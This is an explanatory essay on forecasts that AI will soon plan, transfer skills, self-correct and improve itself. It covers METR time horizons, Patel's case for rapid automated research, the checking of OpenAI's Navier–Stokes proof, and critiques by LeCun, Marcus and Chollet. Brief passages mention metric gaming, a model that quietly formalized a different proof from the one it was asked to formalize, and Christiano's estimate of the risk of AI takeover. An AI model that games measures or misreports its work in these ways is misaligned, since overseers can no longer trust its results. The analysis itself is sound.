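# Whether AI systems will soon transfer knowledge across domains and improve themselves

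## The five capabilities being forecast

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often concern five capabilities: planning, common sense, cross-domain transfer, self-correction and self-improvement. Most adults can plan a journey, know that a dropped glass will break, carry a habit from one job to the next and catch some of their own mistakes. Researchers disagree about how well current AI systems can do these things, and disagree more sharply about self-improvement, which in this debate usually means that AI systems help to build better AI systems. If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities that today's systems lack might arrive sooner than past progress suggests, so a forecast about self-improvement affects forecasts about the other four.

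John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, discussed both common sense and self-improvement in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). He proposed a program called the "advice taker", whose behaviour users could improve by telling it things, with little or no knowledge of how it worked. He defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what people tell it and what it already knows. He ultimately wanted a program that learns from experience as well as people do, and he thought the field was far from it. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already adjust the weight it gave each feature of a position, but McCarthy wrote that no scheme of the time could discover a principle as abstract as "the opposition" in checkers. He also listed features that a system of human-level intelligence should have, including an improving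 mechanism that can itself be improved.

The best-known account of machines improving machines comes from Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument needs a further premise, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who stated that premise in 2010 as the claim that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Much of the present dispute is about whether something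 like this claim is true.

### How current systems are made and run

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are set by training. For the first stage, called pretraining, developers collect an enormous amount of text, often with images and other data. The model predicts how a passage continues, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the real continuation slightly more likely. After trillions of words, the model has learned grammar, facts and much of the reasoning that people have written down. Developers usually then train it further on examples of good answers and on human ratings, so that it follows instructions.

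The next capability is reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose answers a program can check, chiefly in mathematics and code. The model attempts the same problem many times, and a program compares each answer with the known result or runs the code against tests. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the kind of text that led to success more likely. Salvaggio (2026), a critic of forecasts of rapid self-improvement, credits this method with a number of recent gains, particularly in coding and mathematics, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He adds that gains on checkable tasks do not imply progress in the other abilities that self-improvement would need.

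This training also encourages models to reason at greater length. A "reasoning model" writes out intermediate steps, and may try an approach and drop it, before giving an answer. This takes more computing time per question but doesn't change the model's weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best on three of the four measures it examined.

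An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a cycle in which the agent observes the state of its task (such as a file or an error message), chooses an action such as running code, observes the result, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The same model can do much better in one harness than in another, so a test score measures the model and harness together. The loop does not ordinarily change the model's weights. An agent may save notes that help it later, but that falls short of continual learning, which is lasting learning from experience after deployment without erasing earlier skills.

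### Planning, common sense, transfer and self-correction

Planning is choosing a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and revising it when the situation changes. A traveller does both if her train is cancelled and she finds a bus, then phones ahead to change where her lift will meet her. An examiner can test a system with a puzzle that has strict rules, such as restacking a pile of blocks one at a time, and use a program to check every move. Halfway through, the examiner removes a block. The system fails if it makes an illegal move or continues with a plan that no longer works. The examiner can also give the blocks and moves nonsense names, because pretraining text contains many finished plans and the system might be reciting one.

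Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that people use without being told. Someone who drops a marble into a cup, turns the cup upside down on a table and then carries the cup to the fridge knows that the marble is still on the table. The same story can be used to test an AI system, which fails if it answers that the marble is in the fridge. A right answer is harder to interpret, because once a question like this circulates online, it can end up in a model's training data, and the model may have memorized the answer. Researchers call this contamination, and it is why examiners have to keep writing new questions.

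Cross-domain transfer is an improvement in one domain that results from training in a different one. An electrician who has learned to find faults by isolating one part of a circuit at a time may, with no training in bicycles, find a rattle in one faster than her neighbour does. Breadth alone does not show transfer, because a model that handles both contracts and calculus may have seen plenty of each in pretraining. To test for transfer properly, researchers take two copies of one model, train one further on mathematics alone, and give both the same legal problems. If the copy with the extra mathematics scores no better, the training did not transfer, however well both copies do.

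Self-correction is finding and fixing one's own error without being told that there is one. A shopper adds up a bill, thinks the total looks low, and finds the line she skipped. To test a model, researchers can give it a mixture of its own right and wrong answers to review, without indicating which are which. They include both because a model can miss its errors or change answers that were right. Outside feedback makes self-correction harder to measure. If code fails a test written by engineers, the test result alerts the system to an error, and repairing the code is then a different and usually easier task.

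Noticing an error may depend on introspection, which means giving an accurate report of one's own internal state that depends on that state. A person who says "I'm not sure of that date" is introspecting well if she gets such dates wrong more often. For a language model, accuracy alone is too weak a standard, because people often write that they are unsure of obscure dates, and a model can copy the remark regardless of its internal state. To test whether a report depends on that state, researchers can alter the model's internal activity and ask what it notices. The model fails the test if its report stays the same whatever they alter.

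### Four meanings of self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more, much as a machinist can use a lathe to cut the parts of a more accurate lathe and use that one to make a third. The machinist is still needed at every step, and a claim about recursive self-improvement means little unless it specifies how much people still do. One could test for it by giving a system the code, data and computing power used to train it, asking it to build a successor, and then asking the successor to do the same. The system fails if its successor is no better than the original, and the improvement isn't recursive if the successor can't build a better system in turn. The term "recursive self-improvement" is used for at least four different things.

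One capability is improving by training on the model's own outputs. The model produces many solutions, some signal identifies the good ones, and training on those makes the next version better. People choose the tasks and the signal and decide whether to release the result. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed outside standard "bounded self-refinement". They found that nearly all the papers they surveyed study it, with people auditing the outcomes.

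Another capability is assisting human researchers. People decide what to investigate and what to believe, while AI systems write code and run experiments. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) recommends this arrangement as a goal in its own right, on the grounds that it is faster and safer than removing people. Two measures of its effect are easy to confuse: uplift, which is how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it, and research acceleration, which is how much faster an organisation's models improve than before. Anthropic reports that its staff merge eight times as much code as they used to. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an independent organisation that measures AI capabilities, cautions that this does not mean they do eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Even a large uplift in research may speed up model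 improvement by a smaller amount if experiments have to wait for chips.

AI doing research without people is a much stronger claim. An AI system would choose the questions, run the experiments, judge the results and build its successor. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term recursive self-improvement for this and says "We are not there yet". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets two milestones on the way. An automated coder can take over the coding in AI R&D (the research and engineering that produce new models), and a superhuman AI researcher can take over the research as well.

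Self-sustaining acceleration is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs such as chips, money and staff do not grow. Suppose people alone need twelve months to build a new generation of models, and that generation doubles the speed of research. The next generation then takes six months. If it doubles the speed again, its successor takes three months, and progress keeps accelerating as long as the doubling continues. If it instead raises the speed only from 2 times the human pace to 2.2 times, its successor takes about five and a half months, and the pace levels off if later gains keep shrinking in the same way. Acceleration can happen while people still do some of the research. Full automation does not guarantee it, because a laboratory staffed entirely by AI could still advance at a steady rate if chips were the constraint.

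The term "recursive self-improvement" also has an older, narrower meaning. Lermen notes in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the idea in 2008, he meant a single AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on. Automated researchers who train a separate new model are doing something different, and Lermen thinks the difference changes some of the consequences.

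Forecasters who expect the same events can still disagree about whether AI will improve itself, because they define self-improvement differently. Ana and Ben, two imaginary forecasters, agree about every detail of December 2027. Researchers at the leading companies still choose the projects and judge the results, while AI agents write almost all the code and run most of the experiments. Models improve twice as fast as they did in 2024, and that rate is holding steady. Ana counts this as self-improvement because AI is helping to build better AI, but Ben doesn't because no AI has built its successor alone. More evidence about 2027 would not settle their disagreement.

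Real forecasters differ in much the same way. In a METR (2026) note, two researchers list the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk among those who, like Ana, count any feedback from a model's capabilities to better models as "recursive self-improvement". Anthropic uses Ben's standard. The two researchers gave up on the phrase as a technical term and instead ask whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Dates for other milestones also depend on which event is meant. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events people may mean when they say how long is left, including the arrival of a system with some particular capability and the point after which human decisions no longer matter.

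### Time horizons and capabilities indices

Arguments about these capabilities often cite a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is, say, 50%. A 50% horizon of four hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model may need only minutes.

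A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR also cannot reliably measure horizons longer than its longest tasks.

A capabilities index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model. Epoch AI's version, the ECI, jointly estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scores have no natural unit, so the index is most useful for judging whether progress has sped up or slowed down. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, partly from internal benchmarks, and its scores do not match Epoch's. According to The Indian Express'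 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR relied on the AECI in November 2026 when it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Neither number measures any of the five capabilities separately. A model's score on an index could rise because it got better at coding, even if its common sense did not improve, and Salvaggio objects that benchmarks cover only problems that fit on a test. A longer time horizon is somewhat better evidence, because long tasks tend to require planning and catching mistakes, but it doesn't show how the model completed them.

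### Three positions

People who hold the fast view expect all five capabilities within a few years, including AI research done without people. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 455* that he now expects AI research to be automated from end to end.

A second view is that current methods lack something essential that more data and computing will not supply. People who hold this view dispute that these methods will produce planning, common sense, cross-domain transfer or self-correction, at least in their general forms. They also doubt autonomous AI research, because it would need all four. Anthropic allows that scaling up present methods might not produce the judgement of a great researcher, though it considers a stall in progress unlikely.

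On the gradual view, AI will do more and more of the work of AI research, but other limits will prevent self-sustaining acceleration. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argues that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon be limited by hardware production and energy. The gradual view disputes only self-sustaining acceleration, so proof that models plan well would count against the second view but not against this one.

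## The case that these capabilities arrive within a few years

The fast view depends on the order in which abilities arrive. Someone can hold it while admitting that nobody yet knows how to give models general common sense or continual learning, because on this view AI only has to become very good at AI research first. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, makes the case at length. With its premises numbered, the argument runs roughly like this:

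1. Abilities that critics said AI lacked have kept appearing.
2. AI is strongest where a computer can check the result.
3. Much of AI research produces results that a computer can check.
4. AI that matched the best human researchers would compress years of progress into one.
5. The AI researchers would then close the remaining gaps, until AI matched human experts in every field.

Patel thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030, and thinks it could come as early as 2027.

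### What changed Patel's mind

Patel came to this view recently. On the Limitless Podcast in 2025, he gave a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual job a person can, by 2040. Early in 2026, he would still have put superintelligence most of a decade away. One of his main reasons was that models don't learn on the job as a new employee does, and he still considers this a problem. In his follow-up of 24 November, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that current models are worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 cannot do his video editor's job. But he has changed his estimate of how soon AI could do the research needed for models to learn on the job.

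Progress in mathematics did much to change it. According to Patel, models in 2023 couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they began to solve open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously attempted. Then in September OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Two years earlier Patel had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why models that know so many fields weren't connecting ideas across them to make discoveries. Patel thinks models now do this in mathematics.

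This history supports the first premise, but abilities have tended to arrive in a narrower form than people expected. Patel once asked Grant Sanderson, of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, whether an AI that could win Olympiad gold wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson replied that winning gold would be one more benchmark. When they talked again in 2026, in *Grant Sanderson*, Patel called that answer wise and correct. The new argument allows for this narrowness, since AI can be bad at most jobs as long as it is good at AI research.

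Patel also points to signs that AI is already speeding up its own development. He cites METR's view that AI use probably accounts for most of Anthropic's doubled pace on well-scoped tasks. He adds that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer of 2026. The second figure is weaker evidence, because it measures what the researchers spend rather than what they get for it.

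### Why AI research might go the way of mathematics

The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that although AI is starting to automate proof, there is very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel grants this and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He argues that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, so the idea of group theory is worth more to them than the answer to almost any single conjecture. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training method produces a smarter model, or the same model more cheaply, and it can use a method that nobody can explain. Patel says that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has needed little new theory in fifteen years. A system that can test thousands of unglamorous ideas would therefore be more useful to an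 AI company than to a mathematics department.

His main example is the transformer, the neural-network design that underlies most current language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many people had already seen the promise of attention, its central mechanism, which helps a network carry information across long sequences. Patel thinks AI is good at this kind of discovery, which takes persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields. But the discovery looks easier in hindsight than it was. In 2015 the transformer was one of a great many possible designs, and researchers had to spend computing time on each one they tried.

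Paul Christiano draws the same comparison with more reservations. He helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he told a Toronto audience in November that machine learning is a lot like mathematics but "messier", more constrained by computing power, and attracts far more attention and investment. The computing constraint is probably the most important difference, because a new training method has to be tested in an actual training run, whereas a model can try a thousand proofs just by reasoning.

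### How far others have checked the mathematics

Since the comparison starts from mathematics, it matters whether the mathematical results are right. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that the fluid's speed grows without limit. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model worked for 88 hours. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, the company's best released model, then took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check made mathematicians confident in the result, but still qualified its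 importance with "if the result holds up to further scrutiny".

Lean cannot check whether the code makes the same argument as the written paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example where the two differ. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with a false proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof, so the success of the Lean code was not evidence that the argument they had supplied was correct.

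They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. The written paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves something weaker. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore very probably true, but the 166-page written argument still needs ordinary peer review.

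The theorem is also narrower than the headlines suggest. The Clay Institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI claims to have proved the two that amount to a disproof, as The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains. OpenAI's construction uses a smooth outside force to drive the fluid, which the official wording permits. But whether an unforced fluid always stays smooth remains open, and many mathematicians care more about that question, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Scientific American*. In September the Clay Institute had not accepted the proof, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. OpenAI says it will not claim the prize.

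Another dispute is about how much the model did unaided. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and they had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on those sessions and says he got no answer. The Pioneer reported that OpenAI at first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use had helped improve its models. On 10 September, after an investigation, OpenAI said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the result in any way. No outsider has confirmed this. If the drafts did help, the result would be weaker evidence that AI can work out its own approach to a hard problem.

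Patel also relies on the larger batch of results, OpenAI's 6 October release of solutions to at least 372 long-standing problems. Each solution took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of the solutions came with formal code, and that OpenAI had posed 4,000 problems in all. The success rate was therefore about 9%. That is still extraordinary for problems that had defeated experts, but OpenAI hasn't published the failures, which would show what kinds of problem its model can't solve.

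Three more announcements followed on 26 October. One was a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space a needle sweeps out as it turns. Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast an algorithm can solve certain logic problems. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, two of the people who proposed that hypothesis are helping to review the disproof, but they stress that their involvement does not certify it.

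The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory is mathematically sound, which is the first half of another Millennium Prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. However, OpenAI had convened this committee, and the 1,147-page written proof, which the physicists do not claim to understand fully, was still secret. A day before the October announcements, an independent panel of mathematicians had advised companies against choosing who sees their results first, partly because it lets them benefit from the reviewers' reputations.

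Patel's argument doesn't require proofs that people can read. If the theorems are true and the models found the proofs, AI can solve very hard problems that come with a reliable checker. For the leading results, there is good evidence of both. But Lean is an unusually strong checker, and AI research has nothing like it.

### How Patel answers his critics

Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, argued roughly that someone has to define a metric before it can be improved, and that a model optimized to raise a score may do so without becoming more capable. She thinks that turning vague goals into measures that resist gaming is most of the work of building AGI.

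Patel replies that AI research already has good measures. In pretraining, researchers can check how well a model predicts text left out of its training data. They could also time how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, count the open mathematical problems it solves, or see whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that improvements to learning methods tend to be general. Researchers built the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting all kinds of text and generating images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple code and are now useful in many other fields.

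This partly answers Wu's objection, because an improvement that shows up on many unrelated measures is unlikely to come from gaming one of them. But some of the measures are much more useful than others. Predicting held-out text gives a precise result after every training run, while researchers would learn almost nothing from the relativity test until a model was close to passing.

Wu also argued that progress depends on data, and that Patel can't just assume AI will supply it. Patel answers with a study he commissioned, in which Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, and others compared public pretraining datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and that the data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. Machine-learning researchers do that work without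 being experts in anything else, so an AI that does machine-learning research could do it too. But the study covers pretraining, so it doesn't show who would write the tasks and grading programs for reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress.

Another reader, who uses AI at work every day, said he sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel replies that narrow progress will turn into general progress. He expects AI that is disproportionately good at machine learning to produce, in a single year, as much improvement as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He expects the models at the end of that year to be generally capable in the way people are. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so progress would have to be about six times as fast as the average over that period. METR estimates a twofold speedup at Anthropic, so most of the acceleration that Patel's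 fourth premise requires is still to come.

### Christiano, Amodei and OpenAI's target

Christiano relies more on the trend. He accepts that AI cannot keep advancing at its present pace forever, but he sees no evidence that it will slow within four years and thinks another ten years of progress reasonably likely. If the next four years bring as much change as the period since 2018, he says, the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything. Automated research would make this happen sooner. He judges that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and asks what would happen if it did the same for machine learning. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down.

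He thinks it fairly likely that what he forecast is still further off. Mowshowitz, who broadly shares his outlook, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He can't mean this in his company's strict sense, which is research without people, because Anthropic estimated that month that Claude led only about a quarter of its AI R&D. In response, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally.

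In a September 2026 post on research acceleration, OpenAI gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. It said it had already built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the intern and still set the company's research priorities, so to reach the target, OpenAI would have to automate much of the judgement its staff now supply. A target is weak evidence that this is possible, although the company knows more than outsiders do about its unreleased models.

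### Company interests and calls for a slowdown

AI companies have reasons to encourage these expectations. Investors who believe AI will soon build better AI have a strong motive to fund whichever company is ahead, and researchers who believe it have a strong motive to work there. OpenAI and Anthropic have turned mathematics into "an unusual form of marketing", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, and OpenAI says it tried the Millennium problems only after hearing rumours that Anthropic had solved one. Patel himself describes some of the results as publicity for future models. He doesn't work for an AI company, but his podcast has carried ads for Google's Gemini and the coding tool Cursor.

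These interests are a good reason to want outside checks on the companies' measurements, but they explain less well why several people who expect these capabilities soon want to slow down. Christiano, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, thinks companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also wants alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, to catch up first. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces his lectures, in which he says that building AI as fast as possible would create about a 50% chance of an AI takeover, though he adds that any such number is subjective.

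Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also called for cooperation and a slowdown, according to the LessWrong post *ai 185 preference cascade*. Clark calls his own forecast a "reluctant view" and doubts that society is ready for what it implies. Some of the forecasts would not hold if people slowed down in response to them. Christiano's one-in-three chance, for example, assumes that nobody slows down.

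### From checkable tasks to research judgement

The third premise is the weakest. A computer can check whether a training run produced a better model, but it can't check beforehand whether the run will be worth its cost. Someone has to decide which of fifty ideas should get the available chips, and guess whether an improvement in a small model will hold in one a thousand times larger. Feedback on such decisions is expensive and sometimes very slow. Patel gives an extreme example of slow feedback in his introduction to *Michael Nielsen*, an interview with the physicist. Ancient Athenians rejected the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun because the stars should then appear to shift, and nobody measured that shift until 1838.

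Edward Witten, the physicist who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that OpenAI's proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. The programme was very complicated but had no obvious obstacles, and Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He sees no such starting point for the second half of the problem, which concerns the masses of the particles the theory predicts, and he guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". On his account, the model contributed enormous persistence on an approach that a person had chosen. If AI research often depends on choosing the approach, faster work on existing approaches will help less than Patel expects.

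The best reply is that AI research resembles Balaban's programme more than ancient astronomy. It has many half-explored ideas, and a small experiment can give an answer in days. Companies also keep records of thousands of past experiments. They could train a model to predict how each one turned out and check the predictions automatically, which would make part of research judgement checkable. Meanwhile, people can keep choosing research directions, and AI that did everything else would still speed up the work.

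Patel's conversation with Nielsen also starts from the observation that science advances faster than its slow tests would allow. Researchers must therefore have some way of recognising a good idea before the evidence arrives. Models may have picked up some of this skill from what scientists have written, but nobody has managed to state it as a task with a checkable answer. A company could measure how much of the skill a model has by asking the model and the company's senior researchers to rank the same proposed experiments, then running them all, including those that both ranked last.

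## The case that current methods lack something essential

Patel's forecast allows for models that can't yet learn on the job, because he expects automated researchers to find out how to build ones that can. Other researchers think the problem is harder to solve. Some say the methods behind current models can never solve it, however much data and computing power companies add. Others expect a solution, but later than the AI companies do. The first claim is wrong only if those methods succeed, while a prediction that the solution is ten years away is wrong if any method succeeds in three.

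### LeCun on models of the world

Yann LeCun makes the best-known claim of the "never" kind. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he agreed that language models are useful and have a market, but he answered "Absolutely no" on whether they will lead to human-level intelligence.

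LeCun argues that to choose between actions, a system has to predict what each would do. He calls the part that makes these predictions a world model, and in a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he said that a system could use such a model to plan. A robot carrying a full cup past a chair, for example, could predict the result of several routes and take one that spills nothing. Language models are instead trained to predict the next word. LeCun accepts that this works very well where sequences are predictable, including in coding and mathematics, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). But most of the physical world is unpredictable in detail. If the cup spills, people can predict that the floor will be wet but not where each drop will land.

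AMI Labs is therefore working on a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. One network turns video or other sensor data into an abstract summary, and another predicts the next summary instead of every pixel. For a spill, training can then ignore the individual drops and keep the fact that the floor gets wet. Fortune (2025) reports that the company also wants its systems to have persistent memory and to plan complex actions.

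LeCun also compares the amount of data a model trains on with the amount a child sees, as IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* describes. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, pieces of text about the size of a word. At three bytes each, that is under 100 terabytes, nearly all the text on the public internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 115 terabytes through sight alone. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

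The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't establish that text is insufficient. Most of what the eye sees in one second repeats the second before, while text contains what people thought worth writing down. Children born blind also learn that cups hold water and that dropped things fall. Many current models also train on images, so a proof that text is insufficient would not apply to them. His point about planning is stronger, because it concerns what the training rewards rather than the amount of data.

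One of LeCun's older arguments has not held up well. In a 2023 talk at New York University, he assumed that each token has some probability *e* of putting the answer irretrievably off course. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. Reasoning models often drop a bad approach and try another, and OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours without becoming incoherent.

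LeCun maintained his position in 2026. In Seoul in October, he pointed out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old does without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in hours. He would be wrong if a robot built on a language model could do a child's chores in an unfamiliar kitchen. He is also trying to show that his alternative works. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study on 29 October in which, they say, a small model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That would be evidence that size is a poor substitute for the right training, but not that language models can never form a good picture of the world. LeCun has a commercial interest in the result, since AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion based on this view.

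Even if LeCun is right that language models lack a world model, AI might still advance quickly, because these models might automate AI research and then help to build a system that has one. To rule this out, he would have to show that working out how to build such a system takes abilities that language models lack.

### Marcus on rules and symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the problem lies in neural networks themselves. He made the case in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), long before large language models. In one of his examples, a network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which end in 0. When the input is 1111, a person who has noticed that each answer repeats the question says 1111, but the network outputs 1110. The last digit was always 0 in training, and no example showed that it follows the same rule as the others.

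An ordinary computer program doesn't have this problem, because it stores the rule itself, "the output is whatever the input was", which applies to any number. Marcus calls this operating on variables. A simple neural network stores only adjustments that fit its examples. It does well on inputs like those examples, which researchers call its training distribution, but can fail badly on others. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI.

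Today's models can copy almost any string of digits. Marcus can reply that the training data has grown to include such cases. If so, failures should move to rarer problems but never disappear entirely. One could test this by teaching a network a rule on short inputs, then asking it to apply the rule to much longer ones without running any code. If it did so as reliably as a program, his claim about neural networks would be false. But people also make mistakes in long calculations, so a network could fail this test and still be as reliable as a careful person working by hand.

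Tools make the claim harder to judge. Coding agents write and run programs, and models for mathematics use Lean to check proofs. Marcus argued in 2025 that models with code interpreters supported his case for hybrids. His opponents can answer that a neural network learned to write the code without anyone building in the rules, and both descriptions fit the same system. If a language model with a code interpreter automated AI research in 2028, Marcus could claim that his theory was right, and the people who forecast 2028 would still be right about the date.

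### Chollet and Sutskever on learning efficiency

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, observes that developers can make a program excellent at almost any fixed task by giving it enough practice data or built-in knowledge. A chess program can beat the world champion and still be unable to play draughts. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and new experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. By this definition, if two systems reach the same score on a new task, the one that needed less knowledge and practice is more intelligent.

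François Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to measure how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as objects and counting, but for years language models did very badly on them. When OpenAI's o3 did well in December 2024, Chollet accepted that it could adapt to new tasks and called it a breakthrough, despite his earlier doubts. Scores on later versions of the test have also risen steeply. But a high score doesn't refute his argument if the model first trained on thousands of similar puzzles. A system that could learn unfamiliar games and jobs with no more practice than a person needs would refute it.

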